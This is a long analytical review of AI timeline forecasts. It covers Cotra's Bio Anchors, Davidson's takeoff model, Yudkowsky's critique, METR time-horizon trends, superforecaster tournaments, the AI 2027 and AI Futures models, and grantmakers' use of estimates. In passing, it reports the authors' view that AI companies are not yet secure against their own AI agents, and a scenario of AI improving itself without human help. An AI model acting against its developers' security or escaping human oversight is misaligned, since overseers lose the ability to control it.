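The 16 months in the second row come from the main study Cotra used, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because she reasoned that researchers can't optimize for it directly, as they can for a narrow task with a clear test. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment moved the date about six years in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones,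 where researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist cited this in an early critique and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated such inputs as single values instead of ranges.

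Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified the weak input, efficiency growth. The table supports him, since tripling efficiency every year moves the date by 12 years. But lowering the number of operations needed by five orders of magnitude moves the date by 15 years, so the analysis would probably have identified that input first. The anchors' estimates of the number of operations span far more than five orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured it since.

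This weakens the most optimistic reading of the record, that Bio Anchors was right apart from one number. Two different corrections both give 2032, so a plausible date does not show which correction is right. One part of the estimate also looks worse now than it did in 2020. Cotra judged that 2020 algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other technologies with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander reports David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms improved enormously over that time. In the simplified version, 2.5 orders of magnitude correspond to about seven years.

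### Davidson's extension

Tom Davidson extended Bio Anchors in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In Cotra's model, companies wait until they can afford one very large training run, whereas in Davidson's, AI systems gradually take over tasks, including improving chips and algorithms, which speeds up later progress. A central quantity is the gap in effective compute between systems that can do 20% of tasks and systems that can do all of them, which Davidson's best guess put at four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap takes ten years without any help from AI, and at 10.7-fold growth it takes four.

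With Davidson's settings, the model put AI that could automate the whole economy at about 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox that gives 2030, and treats it as the result of using the measured growth rates.

The recalculation also depended on judgment. The new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Because Davidson's model already specified how much more compute it takes to get from 1% to 100%, this estimate lowered the final compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. The two changes together gave late 2028, before Crox allowed for companies running short of money. The updated model's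 early date is therefore based partly on measurements and partly on an estimate of how much current AI can do, about which forecasters disagree a great deal.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the method could not work, whatever the inputs. His dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating the computing power of the brain. Moravec's parameters turned out not to describe how people built AI. Yudkowsky expected the same of Cotra's, because a number such as "operations needed to train a brain-sized network" may not refer to anything in the first system that works. On this view, estimates of something you do not understand have a problem beyond imprecision, which averaging six of them doesn't fix.

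Yudkowsky also cited *Platt's Law*, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. A 2020 forecast of 2050 fits the rule. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable parts had just produced the psychologically comfortable date.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) answers that the report does not assume AI will arrive by the route it describes. If companies could afford the brute-force route by a certain year, someone would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by then, so that year is a "soft upper bound". In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky used this reasoning to give his own probabilities of at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He said he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%.

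Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit Platt's Law only loosely. His own median forecast for transformative AI was 40 years away, while people he knew who had read the same report expected it within 15 years. The report therefore didn't lead all its readers to the same forecast, but this also means it did little to settle when transformative AI would arrive.

An early arrival cannot refute an upper bound, so reading Bio Anchors as one protects it from the error it seems to have made, which is forecasting too late. Cotra's text already contained the argument for this reading, so Karnofsky did not invent it after a failure. But Cotra also considered reasons why her estimates might be too early, and concluded that it was most reasonable to read them as a rough central estimate, so it is fair to score them that way.

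Both sides have since claimed to be partly right. Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, and most people who follow the subject now agree. Alexander credits him with good reasoning, because he had argued that AI would come early whether deep learning paid off quickly or researchers had to look for something better. Alexander thinks deep learning did pay off quickly, and that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Some of Alexander's readers disagree about the shift, and count *test-time compute*, which lets a system work longer on each question, as the sort of change Cotra's model could not represent.

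One of Yudkowsky's more specific guesses was that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at roughly the level one would expect of GPT-4. Systems have gone far beyond that level, but developers also added new training methods, so this progress is imperfect evidence against his guess.

Events have not yet shown whether Cotra or Yudkowsky forecast better. When Alexander says that a corrected model gives 2030, "which matches the current vibes", he is comparing a forecast with other forecasts. Cotra's model gave about a 17% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2036. If it arrives by then, her Brier score will be 0.69, against 0.36 for somebody who had said 40% (lower is better). The 40% forecast would be clearly better, but on only one event. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the scores will be 0.03 and 0.16. We can't calculate Yudkowsky's score because he gave few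 numbers. The only one that Alexander could find in 2022 was an offer of even odds on 2030, which was not entirely serious.

A commenter on Alexander's review suspected that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have unconsciously adjusted another input to keep a respectable date, an effect close to Platt's Law. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had found only one directly usable study, which left her little freedom. The commenter replied that her 2022 update changed several other inputs and got a date ten years earlier, so a reasonable version of the model could have produced shorter timelines from the start. Nobody can settle this from the report itself, and the same doubt applies to Carlsmith's estimate.

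### One line through METR's data

A trend line has far fewer parts to adjust. In 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later, so the trend implied a horizon of

60 × 2^(346 ÷ 207) ≈ 190 minutes.

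METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. At the old rate, AI would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

METR changed its methods between the two measurements. It introduced a new version of its task suite in January 2026, and in March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%. These changes do not explain the forecast's error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is still about 60 minutes on the new suite, and even if the 12-hour estimate were a further 20% too long, the corrected figure would be three times the forecast.

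METR also noted in 2025 that horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months in the most recent data. Extending that pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about seven hours for February 2026, which is still too short but much closer than the forecast from the six-year trend. The forecaster had no formula for choosing between six years of data and one year of faster growth, so extrapolating the trend still required judgment.

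### What the panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about near-term events as well as extinction. Four of the AI questions had resolved by the middle of 2025, when the institute scored them. Three were about the best scores AI would reach by then on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

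| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median AI expert in 2030. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who had the best records on other subjects, did so by more. Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

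All four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who underestimated that would miss all of them. The evidence against the superforecasters is therefore closer to one bad miss than to four. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' chance of being this surprised would be about one in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence against them.

The panel's forecasts about computing can also serve directly as inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, who wrote up the comparison with the institute, found questions that matched some of the model's inputs.

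| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $400 million (GPT-4.5, early 2025) |
| Price of an operation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | too early to say |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | too early to say |
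| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.75 years |

Cotra's forecast of training cost was 2.5 times too high, and the superforecasters' was about 11 times too low, although they made theirs two years later and for an earlier date. Some superforecasters used outdated figures and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Many took the current cost of a training run and multiplied it by a modest factor. Part of the gap in computing prices between the two forecasts arose because the tournament asked about retail prices, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get.

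The superforecasters did better on algorithms, the input that made Cotra's forecast wrong. However, their question was about image recognition, the same narrow measure that Cotra had deliberately adjusted. Their faster rate would not have corrected their date anyway, because her model limits how far better algorithms can reduce the computing requirement.

With the tournament's median inputs, Bio Anchors gives a date of about 2090, 40 years later than Cotra's. The chance that a company can afford transformative AI by 2050 falls from 46% to about 20%. The inputs most favourable to early AI give about 2065, and the least favourable give a date after 2100. Hadshar attributes the later date mostly to slower growth in spending and a slower fall in prices. A bad forecast of what companies would pay for computing in 2024 therefore made the model's date decades later.

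In the tournament's closing survey, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, whereas Cotra's model gives 35% with the superforecasters' inputs. The survey counted transformative AI as having arrived once the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters probably rejected Cotra's assumption that computing power is the main obstacle, and it was reasonable to do so.

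But some of their answers contradicted each other. They gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts were less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. A model that calculates a cumulative probability for each year cannot produce this contradiction.

The wording of a question can change a panel's forecast by more than the difference between two models' forecasts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

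A more recent panel also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, and it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. When the test came out in mid-2025, the best AI models solved none of these problems without outside tools. The median expert expected the best score in 2026 to be 14%, but AI reached 33%. These experts had already seen ChatGPT and several years of AI breaking records, so the tournament's misses probably weren't only due to asking people in 2022.

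### Whether extrapolation beats intuition

The AI Futures Project prefers quantitative trends to intuition, and its examples are forecasts of human-level AI that started from the brain's computing power. Besides Moravec's forecast, it cites those of Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 both predicted the late 2020s. The project thinks these forecasts compare well with what most people at the time would probably have said. Karnofsky made a similar case for Moravec's forecast in 2021, arguing that "a few decades" was a better answer in 1988 than "nowhere close".

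These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Moravec's date of 2010 was wrong, and he had already changed it to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil and Legg may turn out to be right, but their date has not quite arrived. The comparison also needs a record of what contemporaries expected, and the project gives only an impression of that. People remember the forecasters who now look prescient, and nobody has collected all the trend lines from the same years that proved wrong.

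The evidence since 2020 is better because the forecasters recorded their numbers before the events, but hardly any of it compares a model, a trend line and a panel on the same question. The closest case is the cost of training, where Cotra's model did better than the panel. The panel did better on algorithmic progress. METR's trend line was about a year late on a forecast made one year ahead, and the superforecasters were ten years late on an Olympiad forecast made three years ahead. These errors are hard to compare because an Olympiad medal is a single threshold, while a time horizon is a scale on which METR already had six years of measurements. Many of the same superforecasters would presumably have extended METR's trend if they had been shown its chart and asked to predict time horizons.

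Nearly all of the misses also have the same cause. Between 2022 and 2026 AI improved faster than almost everybody expected, because companies spent enormous sums and algorithms improved quickly. That made Cotra's date too late, METR's seven-month line too slow and both panels too cautious. The many resolved questions therefore amount to perhaps one or two independent outcomes, and it takes about forty to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. In such a period, any method that leans towards fast progress scores well, whatever its other merits. If chip supply or investment stalled for a few years, the cautious panels would score better, and the people who had extended the steepest line would score worst.

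## The AI 2027 and AI Futures models beside their authors' own views

No forecast of transformative AI has reached its predicted date yet, but one team has documented in unusual detail how its model and its own judgment influenced each other. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues published a timelines model with their scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland also gave his own date, which was later than the model's. The team replaced the model in December 2025 and has updated its forecasts twice since.

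### The April 2025 model

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the scenario's date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024, and did not come from the model. Kokotajlo's intuition was that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. The team built the timelines model late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they used it mainly to explain their reasoning. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028.

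Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model to forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, a system as productive as an AI company's coding staff would be if the company had 30 copies of every coder, each as good as its best coder and working 30 times faster. They estimated the date in two ways.

The first method, *time horizon extension*, started from AI's time horizon at 80% reliability, about 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. They gave about 40% probability to the horizon doubling every 4.5 months, and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They then moved the date earlier because they expected AI to speed up AI research in the meantime.

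They preferred the second method, *benchmarks and gaps*. It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering. It then extended time horizons to month-long tasks and added time for several remaining gaps, such as handling more complex code. The gaps totaled about two years. Lifland's median date with this method was December 2028.

### A curve that reaches infinity

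In June 2025 titotal pointed out that the accelerating curve in the first method reaches an infinite time horizon on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The starting horizon and the target hardly matter, because any number of doublings fits into those 45 months. The table shows how long the two curves take, without accounting for AI speeding up research. It counts 2,000 working hours as a year.

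| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 1 trillion years | 238 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

A Reddit user reran the simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs without the accelerating curve took much longer.

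As titotal acknowledged, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But using one requires strong evidence, and titotal found little. Once they included the speedup from AI research, the accelerating curve did not match METR's past measurements, and even the supposedly exponential curve accelerated. Running the model backwards implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic himself guessed that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

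METR's chart had only 11 data points, and the first method had about nine parameters. Two simpler curves with three parameters each fitted the points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months. To show how much freedom a modeller has, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain data points don't count. The table shows when each curve reaches the two authors' targets.

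| Curve | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) | Lifland's target (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, Jurkovic's parameters | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
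| Growth that levels off | never | never |

In August 2026 the *AI 2027* team still thought full coding automation was in the future, so the fastest curves now look too early. The other four remain possible, although they differ by a decade or more.

The write-up also did not match the code. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and found that AI would probably match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulations instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first called this mismatch a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table in the write-up, but still thought the text misled readers.

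The best-known graph of the forecast had a similar problem. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and no version of the code had produced the curve. Members of the team had posted new AI results on the graph as weak evidence for their forecast. Lifland then plotted actual simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

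### What the authors conceded and defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed to correct the graph, to explain that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment, and to say that even the "exponential" version accelerates. They also dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, that companies now release systems sooner after training them. As titotal had shown, shorter release delays would make recent progress look faster than it was.

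They defended the idea of acceleration. Lifland thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, but he accepted that the exact curve was a fairly arbitrary choice. He said that even without built-in acceleration, his latest model would give a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

Lifland also defended the model more broadly, saying it was flawed but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it gave others something to improve. A commenter objected that being the best forecast available does not make an analysis rigorous, and that someone who picks a sensitive curve and then parameters that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs but probably had to some extent. He was also reluctant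 to add a prominent warning about the guesses because he feared some readers would dismiss a useful model, though he admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

Another reply to titotal was that people who plan ahead have to act on some flawed model anyway. A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job in AI safety relies on a guess about when powerful AI will arrive, even if she has never read a forecast. Titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, which is good advice if she can start the doctorate and leave after two years with a master's degree. If she has to commit, she does need a forecast, but that doesn't make AI 2027's trustworthy, and she could use METR's trend or a spread of titotal's curves instead.

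### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the team's earlier model, follows AI progress through three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff and is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The model starts with METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon an automated coder needs. It then allows for slower growth in chips, money and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for successive doublings of the horizon getting easier.

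The second stage ends with AI that can also match the best human researcher's *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Such a system could do all of an AI company's research. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

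In the third stage AI improves itself without human help. Progress explodes if each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* model each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took six months, all of them together would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. With the new model's median settings, better taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so the first three would take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months. More computing power could still keep progress going. Better taste alone produces ever-faster doublings in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to progress that speeds up at first and then slows.

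With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. This was much later than the old time horizon method's dates of January 2027 if doublings accelerated and September 2028 if they did not. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year gap between January 2027 and December 2031.

| Change | Years later |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 |
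| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 |
| Experiments need computing power as well as people | about 1 |

Only about 0.6 years of the first row came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the model.

On one reading, the team learned something by building the new model. The team had not realized that its old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even though good ideas get harder to find. The team also found a bug in how the old model estimated AI's help with research between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder. titotal had called this part of the model unjustified. In June, Lifland and Kokotajlo had not studied that criticism closely, and the speedup seemed intuitively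 reasonable to them.

On the other reading, the date reflects the modeller's choices. The team fixed a bug, which was plainly a mistake, but it also replaced an optimistic way of filling in the years before the milestone with a more pessimistic one, and a reasonable modeller could have preferred either. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old time horizon method's median date. All of the old simulations used a structure that the team abandoned within nine months.

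Both readings are right about part of the five years. The corrections are good evidence that modelling improved the team's reasoning, but a reader in April 2025 could not have known that corrections of several years were coming, and the next version may be wrong by as much.

### Model and judgment side by side

In April 2025, Lifland's preferred method predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but his own median was 2030, mainly because he thought the model might contain a conceptual mistake or leave something out. When he later adjusted the AI Futures model's date from late 2030 to mid-2032, he allowed less for unknown mistakes because the team had tested this model better.

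He wrote that he was glad to have pushed the first date back, since 2030 now looked "more right". But he was comparing it with his newer model, because it was too early to know when a superhuman coder would arrive. A better argument for his adjustment is that most of the errors the team reported in its models, including the bug, the overlooked assumption about ideas and the missing limit on experiments, had made modeled progress too fast. In August 2026 the team added the time needed to retrain AI systems with new methods, which also slowed the model's third stage.

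Lifland sometimes expects faster progress than the model does. In January 2026, his date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out AI's improvements to chip design and production and its automation of the wider economy, both of which should speed up the later stages.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding automation was less than five years away. He trusted it partly because he had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 scenario, almost entirely from intuition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that scenario a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years, though its author also helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo still kept the model's median. He added that he had private information favouring earlier dates and expected to move his forecast earlier within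 a month or three. Forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should normally do so at once, so following the model may have left his date later than his evidence justified.

The history of the two men's forecasts suggests how much the models influenced them. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists their past medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives each man's latest median as of the date shown.

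| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for Lifland's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early versions of the model; high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The published model |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
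| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |

The models therefore changed Lifland's mind. But after 18 months of work, they had returned his forecast to about 2035, where it started. Perhaps the first model misled him and the second corrected the error. He may also understand the question much better than he did in 2024, but we can't tell that from the date he forecasts.

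In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the benchmarks and gaps argument convinced him. He then admitted that the argument probably convinced him because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from training larger systems, had already shaped his intuitions. If so, part of the model's influence on him came from those events.

Publishing several dates also confused readers. Newspapers compared 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, with the new model's median. The most likely year comes before the median when AGI might arrive decades from now but can't arrive before today, so a forecaster whose views hadn't changed could appear to have delayed her forecast. Several newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's parameters, which the model's website showed by default. Lifland and colleagues changed the default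 to Kokotajlo's.

### The revisions of 2026

By April 2026, as he had expected, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland's moved from early 2032, slightly earlier than his December date, to mid-2030. Three months of revisions had cancelled much of the delay the new model had introduced. A commenter on the update noted that the timelines of Kokotajlo and his colleagues now lay between their original ones and those of late 2025.

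In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) addressed one of the model's main weaknesses, its reliance on a guessed time horizon for the automated coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one based on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They gave coding uplift the most weight.

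A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

which gives about May 2028. The target matters much less here than in the toy model of time horizons, since an uplift of 32 would add only about four months. The current uplift matters more. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026, the average (geometric mean) was 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.04 gives a wait of 44 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

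All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He did not think he had forced them to agree, because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. But the methods are less independent than they look. The same people guessed the parameters for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. And the three methods only determine how capable an automated coder must be. They share the rest of the model, including the growth of computing power.

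Each author still adjusted the output differently. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier, and Lifland again moved his later. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model put the chance of an automated coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

Kokotajlo's one-month change came from grading *AI 2027*. The team compared the scenario's predictions with events to estimate how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. Its estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and roughly 70–90% in August, and it used 75% from that range. The scenario has an automated coder arriving at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would arrive after 1.75 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, in mid-2027, and at 65% it would arrive at the end of 2027.

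This calculation assumes that reality will stay the same fraction behind the scenario. That is doubtful, because most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027, when AI begins to automate research. If reality is slower because AI helps researchers less than the scenario assumes, it will fall further behind as the scenario speeds up.

The grade also depends on what the team counts. Its worst miss was public awareness of AI, which it measured with a survey that showed no progress. Kokotajlo thought the team should perhaps have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't speed up AI progress. Leaving it out would have given an earlier date. A commenter agreed but trusted the survey more than the authors' impression that people were talking about AI more. The team had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the story began, which reduced the measured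 pace.

Other predictions were easier to check. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by the middle of 2026, but this had not happened. The prediction that the best Chinese systems would be about six months behind was roughly right. The scenario also has the leading American company secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, but the authors thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure even against their own AI agents.

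### Before the milestones arrive

So far, the record shows how the model and the authors' judgment affected each other, but it can't show which forecasts better. Nobody knows what Lifland and Kokotajlo would have believed without a model, so there is also nothing to compare their forecasts with. Sharing a model has not made them agree. A reader of the August update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that Kokotajlo expected AGI within two and a half years, yet the gap between his median and Lifland's had not narrowed. Lifland found this somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred a group with varied views, at least until one member clearly did better on short-range forecasts.

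Some of the inputs can be tested before the milestones can. Kokotajlo's numbers imply that coding uplift will be a little over 6 by August 2027. A good study that found 3 would count against them, but researchers would first have to agree on how to measure uplift, and estimates for 2026 already range from barely 1 to 4. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new evidence should, on average, narrow the model's range. New evidence could also widen the range, especially if AGI came to look further away, because the probability would then spread over more years.

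The August update also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the authors had already assumed this, while others had not thought much about it. If governments slow AI down, the late arrival of a superhuman coder will not show that the new dates were wrong. If one arrives in December 2028, the first model's date will be exactly right and Lifland's date of 2030 will be too late. But the first model produced that date with a bug and an assumption that its authors have since rejected, so its accuracy would be little reason to trust their next model.

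## How AI safety funders weigh estimates against judgment

AI safety funders have to choose between grants before they can find out which forecasts were right. Much of their approach comes from GiveWell. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), began as a project inside GiveWell, and the two still sometimes evaluate opportunities together.

### GiveWell's estimates

GiveWell estimates how much good a programme does per dollar and compares it with giving the money directly to very poor households. In the early 2020s it generally looked for programmes about ten times as good as cash. Some inputs, such as how many deaths malaria nets prevent, come from trials, while others, such as how much a child's life is worth compared with doubling a family's income, are value judgments.

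GiveWell often cuts an estimate heavily before using it. A long-running study in Kenya found that children treated for parasitic worms earned more as adults. GiveWell thinks the true effect is probably much smaller, so it counts only about 13% of the measured effect. Karnofsky's formula for shrinking an estimate toward a prior gives a cut that deep when the estimate's error is about 2.6 times as large as the spread of the prior.

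GiveWell has good reason to be wary of such figures. In 2011 it checked a widely cited estimate that one kind of deworming cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. Experts had relied on the figure for years. GiveWell's staff obtained the spreadsheet behind it and found five errors. The corrected cost was about $326, almost a hundred times as much. But GiveWell could find the errors only because somebody had written the calculation down. It could not have done the same check on an expert's impression that deworming was cheap.

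GiveWell also uses criteria that it does not convert into cost-effectiveness. In 2014 it rated options on several criteria, each on roughly a 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) scale, and favoured those that did well on more than one. It was investigating animal suffering, global catastrophes and American intellectual property law at the same time, without first deciding which mattered most. Karnofsky thought the cost-effectiveness estimates were probably more useful for clarifying views than for ranking charities. Someone estimating the value of a malaria net has to ask how long nets last and how many families use them, and learns which answers are missing even if she distrusts the total.

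AI safety funders inherited these habits but lack most of the data. GiveWell can discount a trial result, but no trial has measured how much a grant for alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a funder must guess that figure before discounting it.

### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to help more funders increase their impact (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its press release, it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and has recently begun to advise other donors.

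Open Philanthropy's numerical bar for grants is clearest in global health. It scores a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year as 1, and in 2023 it was looking for grants that do about 2,000 times as much good per dollar. For catastrophic risks, its figures have been much rougher. In a 2021 interview, Ajeya Cotra gave an estimate of about $200 trillion per world saved, based on what very large spending on biosecurity might achieve. To meet that bar, a $20 million grant would have to reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the bar can rule out grants that look hopeless but is little use for ranking good ones.

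Open Philanthropy also decided not to allocate all its money according to one estimate. Suppose one set of values and assumptions implies that AI safety is a hundred times as valuable as malaria nets. A funder who trusted the calculation completely would stop buying nets until AI safety had run out of good projects. Karnofsky instead proposed *worldview diversification*, which means giving substantial sums to each of several plausible worldviews, such as one that gives most weight to future generations and one that gives most weight to people alive today. He argued that returns diminish within each area, that nobody knows which worldview is right, and that a funder learns by working in several fields. This limits the influence of each estimate, as cluster thinking does, but the funder still has to choose the size of each share by judgment.

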